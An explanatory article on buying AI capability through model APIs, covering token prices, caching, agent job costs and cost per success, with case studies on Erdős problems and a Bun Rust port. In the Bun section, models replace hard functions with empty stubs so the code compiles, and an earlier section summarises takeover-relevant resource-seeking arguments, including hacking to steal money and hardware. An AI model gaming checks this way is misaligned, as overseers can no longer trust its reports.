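# Renting AI capability through model APIs without owning compute

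## What is bought when someone buys tokens

Companies that develop large AI models usually sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text over the internet to a model on the seller's computers and receive text back. The customer needs an account and a means of payment but does not need to own chips. The seller charges by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In November 2026, a million tokens generated by GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's model for complex projects, cost $40, according to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026).

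Before anyone sold tokens, AI theorists asked how readily a person, a company or an AI system could turn money into thinking power. The price per token looks like an exchange rate between the two, though how well it works as one depends on what the seller hands over and what it keeps.

### How a sale works

The customer's program sends a request containing instructions, a question and any documents the model should read. Software in the seller's data centre splits the text into tokens. The model then uses its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to compute an answer one token at a time. The seller returns the answer with a count of the tokens read and written, and adds the charge to the customer's bill.

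Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a worked example in *Pricing* as it stood in early October 2026. A one-hour programming session with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input costs 25 cents and the output 37.5 cents. Anthropic adds 8 cents for hosting the session, for a total of 70.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens repeat text that Anthropic's servers have recently processed and stored, those tokens are charged at a tenth of the normal rate and the total falls to 52.5 cents. For scale, Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000.

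Buyers pay for the amount of text, regardless of its value. Anthropic does not charge for a web search that ends in an error, but a wrong answer costs as much as a right one of the same length. The buyer receives the answer but not the model's weights, which stay on the seller's machines.

### Who sells

Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell tokens directly through their own platforms, and Anthropic accepts major credit cards for standard accounts. The large cloud companies sell access to many of the same models to customers who already rent computers from them. By November 2026, Anthropic offered *Claude Fable 5.2*, its model for the hardest technical work, on its own platform and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

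Who operates the service and who bills for it vary by seller. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon does both. On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic operates the service and reports charges every hour in units of one cent, and Amazon's marketplace only collects the money. Shopping around saves little at list price. On 18 November 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed identical standard rates at OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, and rates 10% higher at the two clouds for service tied to a region in the United States. Large customers can negotiate discounts.

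Authorised resellers buy access with the developer's permission and resell it through their own accounts, often as part of another product. Anyone with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model and sell its output, because the developer has published the weights. Every seller of a closed model needs the developer's permission, so the developer can take the model off the market however many companies sell it, which no single company can do with an open-weight model.

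### Renting against owning

An actor who doesn't want to rent a strong model by the token can train one. Developers rarely publish the cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Leading developers have used much larger training runs since, so hundreds of millions of dollars is a cautious rough estimate for a frontier model in 2026. Training also takes staff, data and months of time.

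The other alternative is to run an existing model on owned or hired chips. This requires the weights, which in practice restricts the choice to open-weight models. A large one needs at least a server with eight data-centre processors, which costs tens of dollars an hour to hire. At an illustrative $30 an hour, the server costs $720 a day even if no one uses it. The same $720 buys 18 million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, and the buyer pays only when they use them. Renting by the token therefore suits small or uneven demand. A hired server can be cheaper under a steady, heavy load if an open-weight model is good enough for the work.

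When it began selling access, OpenAI similarly explained in *OpenAI API* (2020) that its models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could benefit from the underlying technology directly.

### What the seller keeps

That first API opened on 11 June 2020 and gave access to GPT-3, a language model. It began as a free, two-month private trial (The Next Web, *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API*, 2020). Developers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was, how risky it was, and who would use it. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI opened sign-up to developers in supported countries but kept reviewing applications and monitoring use (OpenAI, *OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist*, 2021). By then the company had become more confident that it could detect and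 respond to misuse, according to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022). It had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, some for purposes it had not foreseen, such as spam for dubious medical products. Its early controls included token quotas and rate limits, which cap how much an account can use in a given time.

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, named this kind of arrangement and made the case for it in *Structured Access* (2022). He observed that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does work. Publishing the file hands over both, whereas selling access through an API lets the developer keep the file and limit how others use the tool. Shevlane argued that publishing only part of the information cannot achieve the same thing, because a user who knows too little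 cannot run the model and a user who knows enough can run it for any purpose. The developer also cannot take information back or stop a recipient from passing it on.

Structured access relies on two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what, and how much. Controls on modification and reproduction stop the user from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the use controls. Quotas also help prevent copying, because a customer with enough outputs can train another model on them.

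These controls leave the buyer without the model's weights, privacy from the seller, or a model that follows only the buyer's wishes. A renter cannot inspect or keep the model, and can change it only in ways the seller offers. In September 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) as not supported for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Requests pass through the seller's computers, and the seller can monitor them, block the account or withdraw a capability after the sale. The model may also refuse a paying customer with a lawful purpose. Exame reported that OpenAI tightened its restrictions on higher-risk cybersecurity requests with the GPT-6.2 models and acknowledged that this could also hinder legitimate research and testing.

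Shevlane raised the objection that structured access centralises power in the hands of developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He added that publishing a model lets each user use it freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about accountability, but less so to a buyer's concern about being refused access, since someone would still have the power to refuse.

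### Money, compute and capability

The idea that an actor can turn money into computing power, computing power into capability, and capability back into money is older than model APIs. In this theory, whoever gains one gains the others. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two writers on advanced AI, relied on such conversions when they argued that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources.

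Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) described a set of "drives", tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. One was to acquire resources. His accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) added money. It argued that a robot built only to play chess needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting both. Paying a tutor means buying someone else's thinking by the hour, and an API makes that kind of purchase routine.

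*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas people fill in their tax returns for instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so. His convergent aims include better cognition and more resources, which are connected because an AI system could use extra computing power to run faster or for longer. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists abilities that would help an AI system take control of the world. They include economic productivity, which earns money to spend, and hacking, which can steal money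 and hardware.

This argument combines two claims, that agents of many kinds have reason to want resources and that resources can be turned into whatever the agent needs. The first depends on the second, because a chess robot would have little reason to collect money that bought nothing useful.

Bostrom noted that an agent without the technology to turn raw resources into useful infrastructure may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that a latecomer may find that competitors already hold what it wants. He also noted that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. An API sells something close to such advice, so when the advice is reliable, an agent that can rent it has less reason to improve itself and more reason to hold money.

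Critics have also disputed other steps in Bostrom's argument. In a review quoted in the reading-group summary, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer and humans to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the claim about motive, imagining an agent whose desires are picked at random. Rationality alone does bias such an agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires, but Gallow found no better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources. How much this counts against Bostrom depends on whether the models include choices where gathering resources would leave the agent better placed for later decisions, since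 that is the reason to gather them.

The dispute over motive matters less for the conversion of money into capability, since a company that wants more capability already has its motive. The practical question is how much capability it gets for its money, which is easier to observe when renting because the buyer doesn't build data centres or hire engineers.

### Five conditions

The conversion depends on price, success rate, quantity, permission and continuity. A simple formula shows how they fit together. Suppose that a buyer has a budget of B dollars and many separate tasks of similar difficulty, and tries each task once. The expected number of finished tasks is

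N = a × p × min(B/c, q × T)

where

- c is the price of one attempt, which depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used;
- p is the success rate, the share of attempts that give a usable result;
- q is the quantity, the number of attempts per day that the seller's limits allow;
- a is permission, equal to 1 if the seller accepts this buyer and this use, and 0 if not;
- T is continuity, the number of days before the seller closes the account or withdraws the model.

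In a hypothetical case, a buyer has $10,000, each attempt costs $4 and has a 50% chance of success, and the seller allows 100 attempts a day for 30 days. The budget covers 2,500 of the 3,000 attempts allowed, so the buyer can expect 1,250 finished tasks. A budget of $100,000 would cover 25,000 attempts, but the seller would still allow only 3,000, so the buyer could expect 1,500 finished tasks, which is 20% more for ten times the budget.

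A buyer can improve some of these terms by spending more. OpenAI automatically raises an account's limits as its use and spending grow. In September 2026, its limits for GPT-6 Astra ranged from 500,000 tokens a minute in the lowest paid tier to 40 million in the highest. Buyers can often also raise the success rate by paying for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Permission and continuity depend on the seller, and ultimately on governments, so a larger budget does not guarantee them. An actor who runs an open-weight model on its own chips avoids most of that dependence but has to accept that model's success rate.

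The formula leaves out differences in the value of tasks. A buyer with a single hard problem cares mainly about whether p is above zero, because no amount of spending helps if the model cannot solve the problem.

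## The price lists of two developers in late 2026

The table below lists the standard rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's main general-purpose models, in dollars per million tokens, from cheapest to most expensive. Customers pay the cache-write price to store text and the cache-read price each time the model reuses it.

| Model | Input | Cache read | Cache write | Output | Rates as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
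| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 | 7 October |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 | 28 November |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $1.25 | $5.00 | 28 November |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 7 October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 21 November |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 27 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $20.00 | 9 November |
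| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $40.00 | 21 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $10.00 | $40.00 | 21 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50.00 | 21 November |

Most of the OpenAI rates come from *Flagship models*, OpenAI's API price list. OpenAI's late-November rate card for ChatGPT Enterprise lists Luna and Terra at the same rates as the API. Most of the Fable 5.2 rates come from Anthropic's page for the model. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the Fable 5.2 cache-write price and the Opus 5.5 rates. The Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rates come from Webmasto's *Claude Haiku 5.5 tanıtıldı, fiyatı Haiku 4.5'in onda birine indi* (2026).

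Output costs five times as much as input in every row. A model can process a whole prompt in parallel, but it writes the answer one token at a time, which keeps the chips busy for longer.

The two companies also charge the same input and output prices at three levels: Haiku and Luna, Sonnet and Sol, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The timing suggests they watch each other's prices. OpenAI launched Luna on 22 September, and two weeks later Anthropic replaced a small model that cost $1 for input and $5 for output with one at Luna's rates. On 9 November Anthropic cut the price of its top general model from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, and OpenAI made the same cut eight days later. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), by then Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google had introduced Gemini 4 Carbon at a lower price and with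 a higher overall score.

*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited its September price cuts to more efficient caching and inference (running a trained model). Lower costs allow a seller to cut prices, and a rival at the same level gives it a reason to do so.

A more expensive model is not always better. GPT-6 Astra still costs $10 and $50, although OpenAI reports that the model's cheaper successor scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Customers who have built and tested software around the older model pay more until they switch.

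### Discounts and surcharges

Both companies adjust the standard rates according to how much text a customer repeats, how long the customer can wait, how long the prompt is, and where the processing happens. Neither publishes the costs behind these adjustments, but the way the models run explains most of the adjustments.

**Caching.** A model has no memory of earlier requests, so a program that uses it for a long task must send the whole history with each request. The model calculates intermediate results for every token in a prompt. With caching, the seller keeps those results and loads them when a later request begins with the same text. Loading them takes much less computation than recalculating them, so the seller can charge a fraction of the input price for that text: 2.5% on Fable 5.2, 5% on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and 10% on GPT-6 Astra.

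The stored results take up memory, which is a reason to charge for writing them. Both companies charge 1.25 times the input price for their shortest storage time, which is five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Anthropic charges twice the input price for an hour, and OpenAI charges 2.5 times the input price for 12 hours. Caching still pays for itself quickly, since sending a passage to Fable 5.2 twice costs 1.275 times the input price with caching and twice the input price without it.

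Anthropic halves its input and output prices for batches, which are large sets of requests that the customer does not need answered immediately. Anthropic can run them when its chips would otherwise be idle. Summarising 1,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens per summary, costs $30 on Sonnet 5.5 at standard rates and $15 in a batch.

Customers can pay double for fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly on Fable 5.2. Chips normally work on many customers' requests at once, and answering one customer faster generally means serving fewer at the same time.

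OpenAI offers more speed tiers. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in a batch, $24 for eligible background requests with an eight-hour completion window, $28 with a two-hour window, $40 at standard speed and $80 in fast mode. The fastest tier, Ultrafast, costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that, which is 12 times the batch price. OpenAI is also winding down Flex, an older half-price service, and will not add it to new models.

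**Prompt length.** OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices of GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, and raises the output price by half. The higher rates apply to the full request, so a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. Long prompts are expensive to serve because the intermediate results for the whole text stay in the chips' memory while the model writes, and the model uses all of them to calculate each new token.

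Anthropic absorbs this cost on most of its recent models and charges the same rate per token for any prompt of up to a million tokens. A prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $7.20 on Fable 5.2 and $18 on GPT-6 Astra. A customer who can split the text into four prompts of 225,000 tokens pays $9 on GPT-6 Astra, but the model then processes each part without the others.

Haiku 5.5 is the exception, because its prices rise fivefold for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, to $0.50 and $2.50, as CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* also reported. About 90% of requests to the previous Haiku were below that length, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*. For longer prompts, the table's matching prices are misleading, because a prompt of 200,000 tokens costs 10 cents on Haiku 5.5 and 2 cents on Luna. Willison (2026),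 in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, concluded that Luna was a much better deal above the threshold.

Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States. OpenAI charges 10% more for processing in a chosen region, on models released since 5 March 2026. Some customers need this to meet legal or contractual rules about their data. It restricts which data centres the seller can use, even when others have spare capacity.

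Customers can combine many of these adjustments. On Opus 5.5, a million input tokens cost 10 cents as cache reads in a batch and $8.80 as new text in fast mode within the United States.

### The bill for an agent job

The bill is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by its price, added together:

Cost = (I × P<sub>I</sub> + W × P<sub>W</sub> + R × P<sub>R</sub> + O × P<sub>O</sub>) / 1,000,000

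where

- I is the number of ordinary input tokens;
- W is the number of tokens written to the cache;
- R is the number of tokens read from the cache;
- O is the number of output tokens, including the reasoning tokens that the model writes while working on its answer;
- each P is the price per million tokens of that kind, after any discount or surcharge.

OpenAI's enterprise rate card gives the same formula, without the term for cache writes. Tools cost extra. For example, both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens that the results add to the prompt.

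The buyer chooses the model and therefore the prices, but has less control over O. A higher effort setting doesn't change the price per token, but it makes the model write more tokens. Willison gave Haiku 5.5 the same 27-token request, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, at several effort settings. The drawing cost 0.09 cents and took seven seconds at low effort. At maximum effort, the model wrote 67,647 tokens, took just over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much.

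An agent adds a great deal of cached text to the bill. Suppose that one works through ten parts of a software project, with 19 steps in each part. Every step adds about 5,260 tokens of new text, such as file contents, test results and the agent's own earlier output. The agent's program sends the accumulated text back at each step, so by the end of a part the prompt has grown to almost 100,000 tokens. Over the whole job, about 1 million tokens go into the cache and the model reads about 9 million from it. If the model also writes 500,000 tokens of output, the job on Fable 5.2 costs

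(1 × $10) + (9 × $0.20) + (0.5 × $40) = $31.80

The table below repeats the calculation for other models and shows how many complete jobs a budget of $10,000 would buy.

| Model | Cache writes | Cache reads | Output | Total | Jobs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.125 | $0.09 | $0.25 | $0.465 | 21,505 |
| Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.50 | $0.90 | $5.00 | $8.40 | 1,190 |
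| Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $1.80 | $10.00 | $16.80 | 595 |
| Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $1.80 | $20.00 | $31.80 | 314 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $10.00 | $3.60 | $20.00 | $33.60 | 297 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.50 | $9.00 | $25.00 | $46.50 | 215 |

GPT-6 Astra costs $14.70 more than Fable 5.2 for this job, and cache reads account for $7.20, about half of the difference. The gap is 46%, whereas someone comparing only input and output prices would expect 25%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 differ by $1.80, all from cache reads. Opus 5.5 has the same cache-read price as Fable 5.2 and saves money only on writing and output.

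Without caching, the job would cost $100 on either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because all 10 million tokens would be billed at the full input price.

How the agent works can change which models cost less. If it often waits more than five minutes between steps, perhaps for a long test, Anthropic's cheapest storage expires and the customer needs the one-hour kind. The job then costs $37.80 on Fable 5.2, more than on GPT-6.2 Astra with its 30-minute storage. If every prompt in the job were longer than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI's long-context rates would raise the cost on GPT-6 Astra from $46.50 to $80.50, while the cost on Fable 5.2 would stay the same.

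Many real jobs probably rely on the cache more heavily than this one. In October Anthropic cut the cache-read price of Sonnet 5.5 from 20 cents to 10 cents, and said that this made most agent work about 20% cheaper. Halving the price saves 20% only if cache reads made up 40% of the bill. In the example they made up 19%, so the saving is about 10%. With the same writing and output, the agent would have to read 25 million tokens from the cache to save 20%. A job of that size would cost $35 on Fable 5.2, $40 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $62.50 on GPT-6 Astra.

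Software the buyer hardly notices can also add to the total. Giving a Claude model Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens of instructions to every request. Over 190 steps, that is about 1.25 million tokens, which would cost $10 on Fable 5.2 as ordinary input or 25 cents as cache reads.

All these totals are based on each model needing the same number of tokens, but in practice models differ. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Mynavi News reported a 22% reduction from GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own test of professional tasks. A reduction of that size would cut the price of the example job on GPT-6.2 Astra by $4.40, making it cheaper than on Fable 5.2. The table also counts attempted jobs, and many of the 21,505 on Haiku or Luna could fail.

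### Flagship prices since 2023

The price of the best available model has not fallen steadily. The table below shows prices for a selection of leading models from the two companies.

| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $150 | $600 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 |
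| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | over $20 | over $100 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

The most expensive entry, o1-pro, was a version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model that used more computation on each answer. Its output cost ten times as much as GPT-4's had two years earlier. Anthropic's prices fell by two-thirds from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, which was listed at $5 for input and $25 for output, and rose again with the Mythos and Fable models. The figures for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, are lower bounds. Apidog quoted Anthropic as saying that Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which puts Mythos Preview above $20 for input and $100 for output.

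OpenAI's flagship prices rose for most of 2026. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 for input and $14 for output. In June, OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT-5.4 at $2.50 and $15 and the newer GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. The input price doubled again with GPT-6 Astra in September, bringing the increase to almost sixfold in about nine months. A 20% cut in November reversed only a small part of that increase.

Each new flagship is a different product from the last, and the developer may charge more for it because it is larger and costs more to run, or because no rival has anything as good. In the second case, the developer may cut the price once a rival catches up. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster than flagship prices, because cheaper models keep catching up with older flagships. Buyers who can wait benefit from this, but those who need the strongest model at release may well pay more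 than they did for the previous one.

The long-run change in price also depends on the kind of work. Between GPT-4 and the flagships of November 2026, the input price fell by 73% and the output price by only a third. Reading a large archive has become much cheaper per token, even before any caching discount. The saving per token on writing is smaller, and current models also produce reasoning tokens, which GPT-4 did not.

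Changes in how models split text into tokens make the list prices harder to compare. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards turn the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, according to a company note cited in eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. A document that was a million tokens on Opus 4.5 is about 1.3 million on Opus 5.5, so the cost of reading it rose from $5 to about $5.20 even though the list price of input fell from $5 to $4 per million tokens. Willison measured about 25% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5 and called this a hidden price increase, but the list price fell so much that the same text still cost 87.5% less.

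## What a finished piece of work costs

The cost of a result depends on the cost of each attempt and how often attempts fail. A price list gives the cost of an attempt, but developers seldom disclose how often attempts failed when they announce a success. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had AI models attempt unsolved mathematical problems and reported both the failures and the spending in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

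### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website that listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. He chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test in which a model has to prove or disprove statements written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program checks each proof. The model works without human help or internet access, but has a computer algebra system and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each problem, which ends when it succeeds, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

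Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It disproved problem 74 with a counterexample, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $81,600 in total, at $300 an attempt, but solved none, so we can't calculate a price per solution for them.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that Astra's expected cost per solution is roughly $10,000, dividing $300 by a success rate of 3%. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time of the run, so the researchers metered its spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. The researchers later recalculated every cost and counted only solutions under $300, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1.

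Further attempts used larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The table below shows the cost per problem, calculated in different ways.

| What is counted | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark run, with every attempt stopped at $300 | $20,265 | 2 | about $10,100 |
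| The same run, with the money actually spent | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,400 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |
| Successful attempts only | $4,566 | 5 | about $910 |

Of the 20 attempts at the five solved problems, 14 succeeded, because Astra solved some problems more than once. Another 172 attempts at 56 other problems all failed. The successful attempts account for about 2% of the $220,000, and nearly all the rest was spent on failed ones.

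Extra money also bought less as spending rose. The first $37,000 or so produced solutions to three problems, and the remaining $183,000 produced two more, at over $90,000 each. Budgets and set-ups varied in the later attempts, so the results don't show how much a buyer would have to spend to solve a sixth.

OpenAI has given a much lower figure for similar work. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's rates. At Astra's prices they would cost up to $4,000, or $400 a problem. Epoch's 14 successful attempts cost an average of $326 each, so the cost per success is about the same. The large difference comes from the problems that a model tries and fails to solve, which OpenAI's figure leaves out.

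Epoch's costs also include the expense of writing proofs in Lean, which many buyers could avoid. A mathematician can cite a known theorem in a sentence, but a Lean proof has to build on results already written in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Some of Astra's failures may therefore have been failures to translate a correct argument into Lean.

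These prices went out of date quickly. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### Cost per success

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a buyer needs 1/p attempts on average, so

Expected cost of a success = c / p

If each attempt costs $20 and works a quarter of the time, a finished piece of work costs $80 on average. But about one buyer in 18 would fail ten times in a row and have spent $200 without getting a finished piece.

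The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a failure does not change the chance of success next time. The Erdős results show how wrong this assumption can be. Astra solved problem 74 in six attempts out of six and problem 126 in four out of four, but failed every attempt at 56 problems. Its 3% success rate is an average over problems it can solve reliably and problems that may be beyond it. A buyer who would accept a solution to any problem on the list could plan on that average, but one who needed a particular problem solved, such as the sunflower conjecture, could have spent the entire $220,000 on it without getting a solution.

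A buyer can't tell from a few failures which kind of problem they have. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. If the true chance of success is one in three, all three attempts will fail about 30% of the time, so some of the 56 problems might have been solved with a few more tries. When the chance is very low, the estimate is almost useless. At $20 per attempt, a success costs $2,000 on average if the chance is 1% and $20,000 if it is 0.1%, and a buyer who has seen 30 failures can't tell which applies.

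The buyer must also be able to recognise a success. If checking an answer costs v, and every answer needs a check, the formula becomes

Expected cost of a success = (c + v) / p

Lean brings v, the cost of checking an answer, close to zero, but most work has no such checker, and v can then decide which model is cheaper per correct answer. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from company data, and priced them at the rates of 6 October. In the basic set-up, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 a task and GLM, an open-weight model, cost $0.055. If checking were free, GLM would be cheaper per correct answer as long as it succeeded more than 1/154 as often as Astra. If an analyst spends $10 of working time checking each answer, the costs rise to $18.46 and $10.06, and GLM has to succeed at least 54% as often as Astra. Where nobody can tell a wrong answer from a right one,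 neither formula applies, because the buyer doesn't know when to stop trying.

Longer tasks also cost more per success because they give an agent more chances to fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, proposed in 2025 that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each stretch of a task. *Agent economics*, a forum post that builds on his model, gives the example of an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task, about 25% for a two-hour task and 6% for a four-hour task. If the agent costs $10 for each hour of task length, a finished one-hour task costs $20 on average. A finished four-hour task costs $640, because each attempt costs $40 and the buyer needs 16 attempts on average.

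Dividing the work avoids much of this. If the buyer can split the four-hour task into four parts and check each one before moving on, the expected cost is $80 plus the cost of the checks. The saving disappears if the parts depend on each other in ways the checks miss.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Until 2026 it was written mostly in the programming language Zig, with 535,496 lines excluding comments. In May, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the token counts. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months before the rewrite, so he is describing a success with his employer's own model.

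For the rewrite, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried them on three files, and then ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. At peak, 64 copies of the model ran in parallel. One copy wrote the code, at least two others checked it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The first full draft did not work. After Sumner sorted out the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The workflows went through these in batches, then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed.

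This was possible mainly because Bun already had a very large set of tests, written in a language that did not depend on Zig. On one platform the tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The model could also use each error to find where to work next, whereas a failed attempt at an Erdős problem may give little sign of how close it came.

The checks still needed supervision. When Sumner's workflow told the models to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones that compiled. He changed the instructions so that the reviewers would reject such workarounds. The finished version passed every test but introduced 19 known faults. One came from a line of code that Rust runs in test builds and removes from release builds.

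Before the new code went into the main version, the models had read 5.9 billion tokens of uncached input and 72 billion from the cache, and had written 690 million. Sumner put the cost at around $165,000 at API prices. Fable 5's list rates of $10 for input and $50 for output reproduce this if a cache read costs a tenth of ordinary input:

(5,900 × $10) + (72,000 × $1) + (690 × $50) = $165,500

The same tokens would cost about $89,000 at Fable 5.2's November rates. Most of the saving comes from cache reads, which fall from $72,000 to $14,400. Sumner's team did not have to pay either bill, because Anthropic's staff don't have to pay for their tokens (Willison, 2026).

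Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port. On that estimate, the tokens were cheaper than the labour if an engineer costs more than $55,000 a year. At an illustrative $250,000 each, including overheads, the engineers would have cost $750,000, about four and a half times the token bill.

This comparison favours the model somewhat. It leaves out the time Sumner spent reading outputs and correcting the workflows, and the work that followed, including 11 rounds of security review and repairs to the 19 faults. The three-engineer figure is also his own guess, and he writes that without the model the team would have kept Zig and gone on fixing bugs one at a time. The port therefore produced something the team had considered too expensive to attempt, rather than saving Anthropic $750,000 in wages.

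### Paying for more effort

Buyers can try to raise p by choosing a higher effort setting. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the effect on five programming tasks, with 11 versions of the instructions for each. On four of the tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded at every setting, so extra effort mostly raised the cost.

The exception was the version of one of these tasks in which the agent received only the original bug report. It succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high or maximum effort. If a buyer can check the result for free, high effort is cheaper in this case as long as an attempt costs less than 2.1 times as much as at low effort. Better instructions had the same benefit, with a success rate of 99.6% on the ten structured versions of the task.

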